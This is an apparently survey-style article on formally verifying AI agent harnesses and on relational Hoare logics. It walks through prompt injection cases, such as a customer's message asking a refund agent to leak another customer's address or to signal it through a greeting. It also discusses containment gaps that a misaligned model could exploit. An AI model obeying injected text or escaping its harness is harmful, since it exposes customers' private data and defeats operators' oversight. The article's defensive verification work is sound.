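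Lean's kernel, the small program that checks proofs, verifies the certificate, so nobody needs to trust the model. A second check lists the axioms behind each proof, to catch gaps that an author has filled with Lean's placeholder `sorry`. Koomullil calls this "computational" verification. It shows that a stated condition holds for the recorded inputs, but not that the inputs are true or that the condition was the right one.

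In a small experiment, Koomullil gave an agent running on GPT-5 nine file-handling tools in a sandbox. The original plan was to plant malicious instructions in what the agent read, but GPT-5 refused to follow them more than 95% of the time. Koomullil therefore inserted 18 unsafe actions directly into the agent's runs, so that testing the gate didn't depend on GPT-5 following the planted instructions. The Lean-checked gate blocked 12 of the 18, while a list of forbidden patterns blocked 5. Neither blocked any of six legitimate but destructive actions.

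The gate reached 67%, short of the 95% target set in advance. Five of the six actions it missed were file deletions under a rule that allowed five deletions, and it correctly blocked the sixth deletion. The other missed action moved a recently modified file, and the rule for moving files had no condition on when a file was last modified. Every action that got through satisfied every rule that applied to it, so the experiment did not contradict the soundness theorem. Whether the five deletions count as failures depends on whether losing those files would have mattered, which the rule did not specify.

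### Proving the harness safe for every output

Run-time contracts also need a harness that applies them correctly. *Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) proves that a harness enforces its policy for every action the model could request.

The proof represents the model as a Dafny procedure that has no body and returns a value of type `Action`. Dafny can assume only the type of the returned value, so it accepts the proof only if it works for all values of that type. Verification researchers call this arbitrary choice of value *havoc*. It extends the free-choice rule of Hoare logic from two branches to every possible action.

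For the refund agent, an `Action` would be `FindUser(email)`, `GetOrder(order)` or `Refund(order, amount)`. The proof has to hold even if the model outputs `Refund(A1, 1000000)` at every step.

Moon and Varshney describe the harness as a transition system in which every step also has a *boundary event*, which is what the harness does to the outside world in response to the action. The notation

$$s \xrightarrow{a\,/\,e} s'$$

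means that action *a* in state *s* can produce event *e* and lead to state *s*′. If the shop has refunded 60 of 100 dollars, `Refund(A1, 25)` produces the event "pay 25 dollars" and raises the total to 85. `Refund(A1, 50)` produces the event "no effect" and leaves the state as it was. The policy is a condition Π(*s*, *a*, *e*, *s*′) on a single step. Here it would say that a payment of *x* may occur only if refunded + *x* ≤ paid in state *s*.

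The proof uses two such systems. The abstract system *M* is a short description of the intended behaviour, and the concrete system *I* follows the harness code. Suppose *M* tracks the amount refunded, while the code tracks the amount remaining. Their states count as related if refunded + remaining = paid. An abstract event "pay 25 dollars" counts as related to a request for 25 dollars sent to the payment service. The concrete system *refines* the abstract one if three conditions hold:

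- **Initial states.** The two initial states are related.
- **Steps.** Whenever two states are related and the code can take a step on action *a*, the abstract system can take a step on the same action that produces a related event and ends in a related state.
- **Safety.** If an abstract step obeys its policy Π_M, the matching concrete step obeys the concrete policy Π_I.

For example, `Refund(A1, 25)` lowers the code's remaining amount from 40 to 15 and raises the abstract total from 60 to 85. The new states are related because 85 + 15 = 100.

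The soundness theorem has two premises. The first is that the abstract system obeys Π_M at every step, for every sequence of actions. The second is that the concrete system refines it. The conclusion is that the concrete system obeys Π_I at every step, no matter what chooses the actions. The proof is short:

1. Take any run of the concrete system, with actions *a*₀, *a*₁, *a*₂ and so on.
2. The initial states are related, so the first concrete step has a matching abstract step. That step ends in related states, so the second concrete step has a match too. Continuing in this way builds an abstract run with exactly the same actions.
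3. By the first premise, this abstract run obeys Π_M at every step, since the premise covers all sequences of actions.
4. By the safety condition, the concrete run obeys Π_I at every step.

In the proof, the model is only the source of the sequence in line 1. The theorem also assumes that both systems have a defined response to every action in every state, so the harness must have one even for an odd request, such as a negative refund.

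### From a 100-line framework to a full harness

Moon and Varshney applied the theorem to PocketFlow, an open-source agent framework of about 100 lines. Their policy lets the agent read files only inside a workspace folder, call only approved tools, and take a limited number of steps. Claude models wrote the specifications and proofs, and Dafny checked them in 1.2 to 2.5 seconds for each path through the two example agents. One generated specification contained a condition that held only because the data it referred to was always empty. Dafny then compiled the verified code into Python. The trusted base includes this compiler, the policy itself, the definitions of related states and events, and the code that turns the model's raw text into an `Action`.

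The file rule shows how much depends on the policy. Under the published theorem, every recorded path *starts with* the name of the workspace folder. `/workspace/../secrets` starts with `/workspace` but leads out of it, because `..` means "go up one folder". Unless other code simplifies paths before the check, the theorem could hold while the agent reads the secrets.

In *L3M*, Eisenach, George and colleagues (2026) prove that their file tools can't name a path that climbs out in this way. L3M, developed at Amazon, is a full agent harness written in Lean, and its agents can edit files, use the network, create other agents and write new tools for themselves. When an agent starts, L3M creates a token for each permission that a person or a parent agent has granted it. Every operation on files or the network takes a token as an argument, so a tool without the right token can't express the call.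 Text that hijacks the model can change which operations the model requests, but it can't create a token.

Other theorems limit how permissions spread. A new agent's permissions never exceed those of its parent at the moment of creation, and no agent can grant permissions to itself. Descendants can still exceed the permissions recorded for the first agent, because a child also gets access to its parent's own branches in the shared code repository, which that record doesn't list. Eisenach and colleagues therefore prove a looser bound that includes those branches.

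L3M does far more than PocketFlow, but its guarantees are more fragmentary. Moon and Varshney's theorem covers whole runs of a framework with four kinds of action, while the L3M theorems cover individual checks. Eisenach and colleagues argue, but do not prove, that these checks combine to make the whole system safe. They also assume that the Lean compiler, six small C files, the Linux kernel and several outside programs work correctly. L3M logs each action before carrying it out, but a crash can still leave it unclear whether the action took effect. A refund agent would then need to ask the payment service whether the refund went through before trying again.

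### Independence from alignment

Moon and Varshney describe their guarantee as independent of alignment, meaning that it holds whether or not training gave the model the goals its developers intended. This is true of the theorem, because none of its premises refers to the model. But to apply the theorem to a deployed agent, they must also assume that every effect the agent can have on the outside world passes through the verified interface. They call this assumption *effect exclusivity*.

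Dafny can't check this assumption, which would fail if the refund agent's process could read a password for the payment database. Moon and Varshney list direct Python calls, open network access and operating system faults among the possible gaps, and recommend running the verified harness inside a sandbox. But sandboxes have flaws too, and they cite Copy Fail, a vulnerability disclosed in April 2026 that had let programs gain extra privileges on Linux for nearly a decade.

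They argue that this is still a better assumption than the ones behind alignment training. It concerns ordinary code, which engineers can audit and repair, and it doesn't become less true as models become more capable, because whether the harness has a hole doesn't depend on the model. That is correct, but the *risk* from a hole depends heavily on the model. A weak or well-behaved model might work next to an exposed password for years without using it, while a capable model with bad goals might find it on the first day. Unless the developers are certain that there are no holes, alignment still matters to the system's safety.

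The guarantee also depends on how narrow the interface is. If the shop added a tool `run_command(text)` that executes any command on its server, the proof would still cover every `Action`, but the policy would have to determine from a piece of text what an arbitrary program will do. Moon and Varshney accept that a general-purpose shell reduces their guarantee to whatever the shell guarantees, and Eisenach and colleagues exclude L3M's unsandboxed shell from their safety argument. This is a serious restriction for coding agents, many of which work mainly through a shell.

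Even with a narrow interface and no holes, the agent can do harm that the policy permits. An attacker's text could lead it to refund every eligible customer in full, even though none had asked, while keeping each payment within the limit. The shop can reduce this risk with a daily cap or human approval for large refunds, and a proof can cover those rules as well. But Moon and Varshney's method can't cover truthfulness or manipulation, because these depend on what the agent's words mean. If the agent tells Ana that her order doesn't qualify for a refund, the harness can check that the message goes to Ana, but not that it is true.

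## How probabilistic relational Hoare logic compares two random programs

The contracts and harness proofs described so far each concern a single run, so they can't show that the replies to Ana are independent of another customer's address.

A one-bit version of the address shows why. The bit is 1 if a customer called Ben lives on Elm Street and 0 otherwise. One agent ignores the bit and sends Ana a 0 or a 1 at random. A second agent sends Ana the bit itself. The second agent has two possible traces, bit 0 with reply 0 and bit 1 with reply 1, and the first agent can produce both. So the second agent obeys every rule about single traces that the first agent always obeys. But the second agent reveals whether Ben lives on Elm Street, while the first reveals nothing about him.

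Unlike the second agent, the first has *noninterference*, which means that changing a secret input does not change what an observer can see. *BiGKAT* (Gomes, Baillot and Gaboardi, 2025) uses it as an example of a *relational* property, one that compares two runs. An agent that greets Ana with "Hi" or "Hello" at random reveals nothing about Ben's address if the odds are the same for every address. If "Hello" has a probability of 50% when Ben lives on Elm Street and 60% when Ben doesn't, anyone who starts enough conversations can work out whether Ben lives there.

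Nick Benton published a Hoare logic for pairs of non-random programs in 2004 and used it to prove that a compiler's changes preserve a program's behaviour. In 2009, pRHL extended this to random programs. *Probabilistic Couplings from Program Logics* (Barthe and Hsu, 2020) shows that pRHL proofs are a formal version of proof by coupling, an older technique from probability theory.

### Couplings

A *coupling* of two distributions μ₁ and μ₂ is a joint distribution μ over pairs of outcomes that keeps each original distribution unchanged:

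$$\sum_b \mu(a,b) = \mu_1(a) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sum_a \mu(a,b) = \mu_2(b)$$

Here are three couplings of two fair coins:

| First coin, second coin | Independent | Matched | Opposite |
|---|---|---|---|
| heads, heads | 1/4 | 1/2 | 0 |
| heads, tails | 1/4 | 0 | 1/2 |
| tails, heads | 1/4 | 0 | 1/2 |
| tails, tails | 1/4 | 1/2 | 0 |

In every column, each coin taken alone lands heads half the time. The columns differ only in how the coins relate to each other.

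A proof may use whichever coupling is most convenient. The two runs are separate hypothetical cases, one for each of Ben's possible addresses, so no fact determines how their random choices are related. The choice of coupling doesn't affect whether a statement comparing the two distributions is true.

Barthe and Hsu's example is a program that flips a fair coin repeatedly and counts the heads. It seems obvious that 12 flips are at least as likely as 10 to give seven or more heads, but a direct proof needs the formula for both distributions. A coupling gives a shorter proof by matching the first ten flips, so both runs have the same count at that point. The last two flips cannot lower the count, so whenever the 10-flip run has at least seven heads, the 12-flip run does too.

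### The judgement and its rules

The basic formula of pRHL, which logicians call a judgement, is

$$\{\Phi\}\; c_1 \sim c_2\; \{\Psi\}$$

where Φ and Ψ are conditions on *pairs* of states. For a variable *x*, *x*⟨1⟩ is its value in the run of *c*₁ and *x*⟨2⟩ its value in the run of *c*₂. The judgement is true if, for every pair of starting states that satisfies Φ, there is a coupling of the two output distributions in which every pair with non-zero probability satisfies Ψ.

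If Ψ is *y*⟨1⟩ = *y*⟨2⟩, then *y* has the same distribution in both runs. For example, the probability that *y* is 5 in the first run is the total probability of the pairs whose first *y* is 5, and the second *y* is 5 in exactly those pairs. Noninterference can therefore be written as a judgement that compares a program with itself. The precondition doesn't mention the secret, so the secret may differ between runs, but the public variables must be equal at the start and, by the postcondition, at the end.

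In ordinary Hoare logic, two postconditions that each hold after a command also hold together. This inference is unsound in pRHL, which requires only that some coupling satisfy the postcondition, so the two proofs may use different couplings. For example, suppose both programs flip a fair coin *x*. With the precondition "true", we can prove *x*⟨1⟩ = *x*⟨2⟩ using the coupling that matches the two flips, and *x*⟨1⟩ ≠ *x*⟨2⟩ using the coupling that makes them opposite.

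Most of the rules resemble Hoare's. In the table, *x* ← *d* is a command that draws *x* at random from the distribution *d*.

| Rule | Form | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| Assignment | {Ψ[E₁⟨1⟩/x⟨1⟩, E₂⟨2⟩/y⟨2⟩]} x := E₁ ∼ y := E₂ {Ψ} | Ψ must hold beforehand with both new values written in. |
| Sampling | {for every v, Ψ[v/x⟨1⟩, f(v)/y⟨2⟩]} x ← d₁ ∼ y ← d₂ {Ψ} | Pair each draw v in the first run with f(v) in the second. |
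| Sequence | From {Φ} c₁ ∼ c₂ {Θ} and {Θ} c₁′ ∼ c₂′ {Ψ}, infer {Φ} c₁; c₁′ ∼ c₂; c₂′ {Ψ} | Go through both programs in step. |
| Case | From {Φ ∧ Θ} c₁ ∼ c₂ {Ψ} and {Φ ∧ ¬Θ} c₁ ∼ c₂ {Ψ}, infer {Φ} c₁ ∼ c₂ {Ψ} | Different starting states may use different couplings. |

Applying the sampling rule requires choosing a coupling, which the function *f* specifies. This function must be a *bijection*, which pairs each possible value of *d*₁ with exactly one possible value of *d*₂, and vice versa. Paired values must also have equal probabilities. Barthe and Hsu guarantee this by allowing only uniform distributions, in which all values are equally likely. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, swapping heads and tails doesn't give a coupling, because it pairs a 60% outcome with a 40% one.

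After the sampling step, the proof concerns one pair of states at a time and no longer involves probabilities. For conditionals and loops, the standard rules require both runs to take the same branch under the chosen coupling. If the runs take different branches, one-sided rules can advance one program while the other's state stays the same. Advancing a loop this way also requires a proof that it terminates with probability 1.

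### Proving the one-time pad secure

The one-time pad is the simplest cipher with perfect secrecy. To send a secret bit *x*, the sender flips a fair coin *b* and publishes *y* = *x* ⊕ *b*, where ⊕ ("exclusive or") gives 0 if the bits are equal and 1 if they differ. A receiver who knows *b* recovers *x* by computing *y* ⊕ *b*. The program is

$$b \leftarrow \{0,1\};\quad y := x \oplus b$$

and the claim is that *y* has the same distribution whatever *x* is. The lecture slides *EasyCrypt's Probabilistic Relational Hoare Logic and Probabilistic Noninterference* prove this as follows, working backwards:

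1. The goal is *y*⟨1⟩ = *y*⟨2⟩ after both runs, with no assumption about *x*⟨1⟩ and *x*⟨2⟩.
2. By the assignment rule, *x*⟨1⟩ ⊕ *b*⟨1⟩ = *x*⟨2⟩ ⊕ *b*⟨2⟩ must hold after the coin flips.
3. The obvious coupling gives both runs the same coin, *v*. This would require *x*⟨1⟩ ⊕ *v* = *x*⟨2⟩ ⊕ *v*, which is false if the secrets differ.
4. Use *f*(*v*) = *x*⟨1⟩ ⊕ *x*⟨2⟩ ⊕ *v* instead. It leaves the coin alone if the secrets are equal and flips it if they differ. Applying *f* twice gives back *v*, so *f* is a bijection, and 0 and 1 both have probability 1/2.
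5. The condition is now *x*⟨1⟩ ⊕ *v* = *x*⟨2⟩ ⊕ (*x*⟨1⟩ ⊕ *x*⟨2⟩ ⊕ *v*). The two copies of *x*⟨2⟩ cancel, so both sides are equal for every *v*.

For example, if the secret is 1 in the first run and 0 in the second, the proof pairs coin 0 in the first with coin 1 in the second, and both runs publish 1. EasyCrypt, a proof assistant for cryptography, checks the proof. The user has to supply *f*, and automatic solvers complete most of the remaining proof.

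The same calculation shows why a pad must not be used twice. Suppose the sender also publishes *z* = *w* ⊕ *b* for a second secret bit *w*. To make the two values of *y* equal, *f* must flip the coin exactly when the two values of *x* differ, and to make the two values of *z* equal, it must flip the coin exactly when the two values of *w* differ. No function can do both if only one of the secrets differs between the two runs, so the proof fails. Reusing the pad does leak information, since anyone can compute *y* ⊕ *z* = *x* ⊕ *w* and learn whether the two secrets are equal.

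### From a coupling to a bound on probabilities

Couplings can also prove inequalities. Let *E* be an event in the first run and *F* an event in the second. If the postcondition is "if *E* happens in run 1, then *F* happens in run 2", then Pr₁[*E*] ≤ Pr₂[*F*], because *F* happens in every coupled pair of runs where *E* happens. The argument about 10 and 12 coin flips has this form.

Often two programs behave identically except in some rare case. Cryptographers call the rare case "bad" and prove the postcondition "if bad has not happened, the two results are equal". Then for any set *S* of results,

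$$
\begin{aligned}
\Pr_1[S] &= \Pr_\mu[\text{first result in } S]\\
&\le \Pr_\mu[\text{first result in } S,\ \text{not bad}] + \Pr_\mu[\text{bad}]\\
&\le \Pr_\mu[\text{second result in } S] + \Pr_\mu[\text{bad}]\\
&= \Pr_2[S] + \Pr_\mu[\text{bad}]
\end{aligned}
$$

The third line holds because the results are equal unless bad has happened. The same argument works with the runs exchanged, so the two probabilities of *S* differ by at most the probability of bad, a result known as the "identical until bad" bound.

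Now suppose the shop adds a filter that checks each message from the refund agent and replaces suspicious ones with "A colleague will reply". To find how much this can change the agent's behaviour, we can compare the agent with and without the filter, coupling the runs so that the model produces the same samples in both. This doesn't require a formula for the model's distribution, which nobody has. Any distribution has an identity coupling with itself, which gives each pair (*v*, *v*) the probability of *v*.

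Until the filter first fires, both runs have the same history, so the model's next reply and the customer's next message each have the same distribution in both runs, and the coupling can continue. After the filter fires, the histories differ, and the proof requires only that both runs end. If the filter fires in 2% of conversations, no outcome's probability differs between the two agents by more than 0.02. If 30% of conversations end in a refund without the filter, between 28% and 32% do with it.

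The bound also limits how much the filter can help. If the unfiltered agent reveals an address in 5% of conversations, the filtered one still does so in at least 3%. The bound is weak for rare outcomes. The probability of such an outcome could rise from 0.01% to 2.01%, an increase of about 200 times, without violating the bound.

The 2% has to come from testing, so it may not hold for customers who try to provoke the agent. The coupling would still be valid for them, but the bound would be useless if the filter fired in every conversation.

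Cryptographers can often calculate the probability of the bad event. Suppose the shop gives each conversation a random reference number from *n* possibilities, while a second version does the same but never repeats a number. The two versions are identical until the first repeat, and after *Q* conversations the probability of a repeat is at most *Q*(*Q* − 1)/(2*n*). For 100 conversations and a million numbers, this is about 0.5%. The switching lemma, a standard result in cryptography, uses the same bound for an attacker who may run any code but can make only *Q* queries.

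### Differential privacy

A difference of 0.02 is too coarse when rare outcomes matter, as they do in privacy. *Differential privacy* mainly limits the ratio of two probabilities. A program is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two databases that differ in one person's record and any set *S* of outputs,

$$\Pr_1[S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\cdot \Pr_2[S] + \delta$$

Here δ is usually tiny. For example, the shop might publish its daily number of refund requests with random noise added. Ana's record changes the true count by one, say from 500 to 501. With suitable noise, no published value becomes more than *e*^ε times as likely.

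The logic apRHL ("approximate pRHL") adds ε and δ to each judgement. Barthe and Hsu describe them as a cost. A proof may treat the two published counts as equal, as if by an ordinary coupling, provided it adds the ε and δ of the noise to a running total. An ε of 0.1 for one day's figure corresponds to a factor of at most 1.11, and ten days' figures total ε = 1, or a factor of at most 2.72. *Proving differential privacy in Hoare logic* (2014) avoids relational logic. It transforms the random program into a non-random one that simulates two runs, so ordinary Hoare logic can prove the original program private.

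### Stability of a training algorithm

Relational logic can also prove facts about how models learn. *Stochastic gradient descent* (SGD) is the basic algorithm for training neural networks. At each step, it picks a random training example, calculates how to change a list of parameters *w* to reduce the error on that example (the *loss*), and moves *w* a little in that direction.

If replacing one training example could greatly change the result, the algorithm would be memorising examples rather than generalising. A training algorithm is *ε-uniformly stable* if replacing one training example changes the average loss on any example by at most ε. Moritz Hardt and colleagues proved such a bound for SGD in 2016. *Proving Expected Sensitivity of Probabilistic Programs* (Barthe, Espitau and colleagues, 2017) gives a machine-checked proof of it.

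Their logic, EpRHL, has judgements of the form

$$\{\Phi;\, d\}\; c_1 \sim_f c_2\; \{\Psi;\, d'\}$$

where *d* and *d*′ measure the distance between the two states before and after. The judgement requires a coupling that satisfies Ψ and under which the average of *d*′ is at most *f*(*d*). For SGD, the two runs use training sets of *n* examples that differ only in example *j*. The proof goes like this:

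1. Couple the random choices so that both runs pick the same position *i* at every step.
2. With probability 1/*n*, the position is *j*. The runs then use different examples, and the distance between their parameters grows by at most some constant *k*.
3. With probability 1 − 1/*n*, both runs use the same example, and the distance does not grow.
4. On average, the distance therefore grows by at most *k*/*n* per step. Both runs start with the same parameters, so after *T* steps the average distance is at most *Tk*/*n*.
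5. If the loss changes by at most *L* times the distance between two parameter lists, SGD is *LTk*/*n*-uniformly stable.

With 10,000 examples, 1,000 steps, *k* = 0.02 and *L* = 1, replacing one example changes the average loss on any example by at most 0.002, on a scale from 0 to 1.

Line 3 holds if the loss function is smooth and convex (bowl-shaped) and the steps are small enough. A neural network's loss is not convex, so two runs can drift apart even when they use the same example, and this bound doesn't cover them.

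The proof in EpRHL needed a complicated sequence rule to average the two cases. *A Pre-Expectation Calculus for Probabilistic Sensitivity* (2019) gives a simpler proof with an ordinary loop invariant and also proves that a classical reinforcement-learning algorithm converges.

Vasilenko, Vazou and Barthe (2022), in *Safe Couplings*, built coupling arguments into the types of Liquid Haskell, an extension of the programming language Haskell that checks logical conditions on code. They used it to verify SGD and *temporal-difference learning*, in which a program estimates how much future reward to expect from each state. In its simplest form, the program updates its estimate *V*(*s*) after receiving a reward *r* and moving to state *s*′:

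$$V(s) := (1-\alpha)\,V(s) + \alpha\,\bigl(r + \gamma V(s')\bigr)$$

Here α sets the size of the correction, and γ, which is less than 1, makes later rewards count for less. Two copies that start with different guesses can be coupled so that they see the same rewards and next states. Subtracting one copy's estimates from the other's then cancels the rewards. If every state gets an update in each round, the largest remaining difference is multiplied by at most 1 − α + αγ per round. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.9 this factor is 0.99, so less than 1% of the original difference is left after 500 rounds. The starting guesses therefore soon have little effect on the estimates, although this doesn't show that an agent acting on the estimates would be safe.

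### Programs that pRHL cannot align

Some true judgements have no proof in pRHL. For example, a program that draws two random bits at once has the same output distribution as one that draws them one after the other, but the sampling rule can't pair one draw with two. pRHL also can't relate a program that keeps drawing until it gets an allowed value to one that draws from the allowed values directly.

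*A quantitative probabilistic relational Hoare logic* (Avanzini, Barthe and colleagues, 2024) removes this limit with eRHL, whose preconditions φ and postconditions ψ are numbers rather than true-or-false conditions. A judgement {φ} *c*₁ ∼ *c*₂ {ψ} is true if, for every pair of starting states, some coupling makes the average of ψ at most φ. Let ψ be 1 if the two results differ and 0 if they are equal. Then φ = 0 means the programs are equivalent, and φ = 0.02 is the bound from the filter example. eRHL can prove this bound in one proof, whereas pRHL needs a separate argument for the probability of bad.

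Avanzini and colleagues prove that eRHL is complete for equivalence, for the largest difference in any outcome's probability, and for differential privacy, as long as the programs end with probability 1. It can also prove every true pRHL judgement about such programs. The key is a theorem that Volker Strassen published in 1965. For a relation *R* between results, a coupling that violates *R* with probability at most ε exists exactly when, for every set *S* of results of the first program,

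$$\Pr_1[S] \le \Pr_2[R(S)] + \varepsilon$$

where *R*(*S*) contains every result related to at least one member of *S*. This inequality treats the two programs' probabilities separately. Rules that deal with one program at a time can therefore prove it, and nobody has to align the draws. As in ordinary Hoare logic, someone still has to find the loop invariants.

eRHL can prove that *randomised response*, a survey technique from 1965, is private, but apRHL can't. To ask customers whether they have ever made a false refund claim, the shop tells each of them to flip a coin in secret. On heads they answer truthfully, and on tails they answer yes or no at random. A customer who has made a false claim says yes with probability 3/4, and one who hasn't says yes with probability 1/4. Either answer is at most three times as likely from one customer as from the other, so ε is ln 3, or about 1.1.

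Avanzini and colleagues also prove that running a private algorithm on a random sample of the records makes it more private. Private training methods for machine learning rely on this result. If the algorithm has ε = 1 and each record has a 1% chance of inclusion, the program that samples the records and then runs the algorithm has an ε of about 0.017.

More recent work extends these results. *Complete Quantum Relational Hoare Logics from Optimal Transport Duality* (Barthe, Gao and colleagues, 2025) proves that eRHL is complete for all bounded postconditions, again for programs that end with probability 1. *Contextual Refinement of Higher-Order Concurrent Probabilistic Programs (Extended Version)* (2025) uses approximate couplings for programs that run several threads at once, which pRHL's simple language does not support. *GradInf* (2026) automatically transforms a random program into one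 that runs two coupled copies, with a proof that the coupling is sound. Its purpose is to estimate gradients, which again applies couplings to learning algorithms.

### Training algorithms and trained models

None of these proofs establishes what a particular trained network will do. The SGD proof covers a loop of a few lines and holds for every training set. It shows that one example has little influence on the result, but a model trained entirely on bad examples could satisfy the same bound. Differentially private training has a similar limit. If Ben's record is in the training data and ε = 1, the trained model is at most 2.72 times as likely to reveal Ben's address as a model trained without it, apart from the small δ. This guarantee doesn't cover what the model does with addresses in a prompt.

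For code that calls a model, the identity coupling works only while both runs send the same model the same prompt. It therefore can't compare a model before and after further training, because the two versions have different distributions. It also fails for the question about Ben's address if the address is in the prompt, because changing the address changes the prompt, and no rule of pRHL relates the two distributions of replies. If the harness keeps the address out of the model's input, the prompts are identical and the coupling works.

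## Comparing two runs of an agent to rule out leaks

Keeping a secret out of the prompt works only if the agent can do its job without the secret. Many agents need private data and also read text from strangers. This exposes them to *prompt injection*, in which someone hides an instruction in text that the agent was only supposed to read, such as an email or an invoice, and the model obeys it. For instance, a customer could end a complaint to the refund agent with a request to include Ben's address in the reply.

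Banning replies that contain the address would not stop every leak, because the customer could ask the agent to open with "Hello" if Ben lives on Elm Street and with "Hi" otherwise. Only a comparison of two runs reveals this leak. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) defines a leak as two runs with the same attacker input in which different secrets lead to different observations.

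### Why noninterference is too strict

An agent's secrets are the private data it can access. The attacker writes some of the text the agent reads and sees some of the messages the agent sends. Noninterference must hold with the attacker as the observer, whatever the attacker writes.

Few useful agents satisfy noninterference. Dongol gives the example of a calendar assistant that answers meeting requests with its user's availability. A different calendar produces a different answer, so the assistant violates noninterference even when nobody attacks it. The usual remedy is *declassification*, a policy that lists what a program may release. Dongol objects that somebody would have to write such a policy for every task, and that it describes what the agent may release rather than what more it releases because of an injection.

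Two systems from 2026 deal with this differently. LLMbda keeps noninterference but lets a program make explicit exceptions. PlanTERS allows an agent to disclose whatever it could have disclosed without obeying any injected instruction.

### Tracking labels through a conversation

LLMbda builds on two earlier ideas, the *dual-LLM pattern* and *information-flow control*. In the dual-LLM pattern, which Simon Willison described in 2023, one model plans and calls tools but never reads untrusted text. A second, quarantined model reads the text but can only return values. Information-flow control labels each piece of data with its source and checks the label before the data reaches a sensitive tool. CaMeL, by Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues, and FIDES, by Manuel Costa and colleagues, combine the two ideas. CaMeL's planning model writes a program, and an interpreter tracks labels while running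 it. FIDES labels messages and tool results, and allows a sensitive call only if the decision to make it is based on trusted data.

*AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) argues that neither CaMeL nor FIDES gives a full guarantee. CaMeL has no soundness theorem, and its tracking misses some flows through branches and doesn't cover the loop that retries failed programs. FIDES has a theorem, but only for one particular agent loop. By design, FIDES also ignores secrets that affect a result only by deciding which step runs next. LLMbda is a small programming language for agents in which every value carries a label and every step passes the labels on.

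In the simplest version, a label can contain U for untrusted, S for secret, both or neither. Ben's address carries S and a customer's message carries U, so a text that combines them carries both. If the program tests Ben's address and uses the result to choose between two greetings, the chosen greeting also carries S, because it reveals the result. A tool that sends messages to customers can check that a message's label doesn't contain S before sending it.

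The conversation with the model also has a single label covering all its contents. Any part of a prompt may influence the reply, so the reply inherits the whole label. Once an untrusted email entered the conversation, all later replies would be untrusted, and tools that require trusted input would reject them. Two commands prevent this. `fork` runs part of the program on a copy of the conversation and then restores the original, and `clear` empties the conversation. To summarise an email, the program forks, clears the copy, shows the model the email and returns the summary. The summary is labelled U, but the main conversation keeps its label because it never contained the email. The quarantined model is therefore a few lines of code that a developer can change, rather than a fixed part of the architecture.

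Decisions can also leak secrets. Suppose the program adds a message to a public conversation only if Ben lives on Elm Street. Adding S to the conversation's label along with the message would not prevent the leak, because if Ben lived elsewhere, the conversation would stay public and anyone who could read it would see that the message was missing. LLMbda therefore stops the run instead of adding the message.

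### Random programs that may not finish

Stopping a run can itself reveal information. In the last example, the run stops only if Ben lives on Elm Street. Garby and colleagues therefore prove *termination-insensitive probabilistic noninterference*, which allows a secret to affect whether a run finishes but nothing else that an observer sees.

Suppose two runs differ only in Ben's address and produce visible results with these probabilities:

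| | "Hello" | "Hi" | No result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben lives on Elm Street | 50% | 40% | 10% |
| Ben lives elsewhere | 50% | 30% | 20% |

The definition requires a single distribution, totaling at most 100%, that gives each visible result at least as much probability as either run does. Here, 50% for "Hello" and 40% for "Hi" meets this requirement. The two rows would become equal if some of the runs without a result ended in "Hi" instead. If the agent said "Hello" 70% of the time and "Hi" 30% of the time for one address, but each 50% of the time for the other, the single distribution would need at least 70% for "Hello" and 50% for "Hi". That totals 120%, so the definition excludes this agent. If both runs always finish, their distributions must be equal.

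The theorem covers every program in the language, including code that the model writes during a run. The proof uses an imaginary interpreter that replaces a computation with an empty value as soon as its label exceeds what the observer may see:

1. The imaginary interpreter gives each visible result at least as much probability as the real one, because it skips computations that might fail or never end.
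2. It never uses a secret, so it produces the same distribution for both addresses.
3. The total of that distribution is at most 100%, so it is the single distribution that the definition requires.

The proof treats the model as an unknown function that assigns probabilities to replies based only on the conversation so far. The proof would not apply to a model that kept hidden information from other conversations, because its replies would then depend on unlabeled information.

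A single run that fails to finish leaks little information. However, a loop outside the tracked program could restart failed runs and extract a secret bit by bit, so agents in LLMbda must keep their retry loops inside the language.

Garby and colleagues wrote the interpreter in Lean and proved that its results have exactly the distribution that the theorem describes. The same interpreter runs the agent and calls the model, so there is no separate implementation that could differ from the verified design. The guarantee still assumes that Lean's runtime and the network code that contacts the model work correctly. Developers must also label data sources correctly and put checks in front of sensitive tools.

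### Explicit exceptions

Sometimes an agent has to act on untrusted text. Suppose the refund agent sorts complaints into "late", "damaged" and "other", and passes the category to a tool that accepts only trusted input. The category comes from a customer's message, so it is labeled U and the tool rejects it. LLMbda's `endorse` command removes the label. If the program maps every answer to one of the three categories, an attacker can influence which one the tool receives but can't insert any other text.

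`endorse` leaves S in place, and a second theorem shows that secrets stay protected regardless of what untrusted text the attacker supplies or what the program endorses. Swapping the two parts of the label would give a command that releases secrets without changing trust. The calendar assistant might need such a command, but the theorem would then protect trust and not limit which secrets the assistant could release.

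### Results on banking tasks

Garby and colleagues built an agent called Randori in LLMbda and tested it on the banking tasks in AgentDojo. Randori's model writes a program for the user's request and tries it on artificial data, so that error messages from the real account can't influence the code. The program runs on the real data only after this trial. The test combined 16 tasks with 9 attacks and ran each combination three times with each of three models. Randori resisted the attack in all but two of 1,296 runs.

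The table compares it with CaMeL on the two models the team also ran with CaMeL. Some CaMeL runs under attack didn't complete, so the totals differ.

| Agent | Model | Tasks completed without an attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randori | GPT-5.2 | 75.0% | 2 of 432 |
| Randori | MiMo-v2.5 | 64.6% | 0 of 432 |
| CaMeL, policy checks off | GPT-5.2 | 66.7% | 1 of 240 |
| CaMeL, policy checks off | MiMo-v2.5 | 70.8% | 4 of 382 |
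| CaMeL, policy checks on | GPT-5.2 | 37.5% | 0 of 231 |
| CaMeL, policy checks on | MiMo-v2.5 | 37.5% | 0 of 357 |

With its label checks always on, Randori completed about as many tasks as CaMeL did with its checks off. The margins of error are around 20 percentage points, too large to tell which of these is better. Randori did much better than CaMeL did when CaMeL's checks were on, but Randori enforces only a subset of CaMeL's policies, which may explain part of the difference.

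The theorem is much stronger evidence that LLMbda protects secrets than the benchmark's security scores are. In 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, a program written for the task would never make the calls that the attack needs, so the attack usually fails even without label checks. CaMeL also resisted nearly all the attacks with its checks off.

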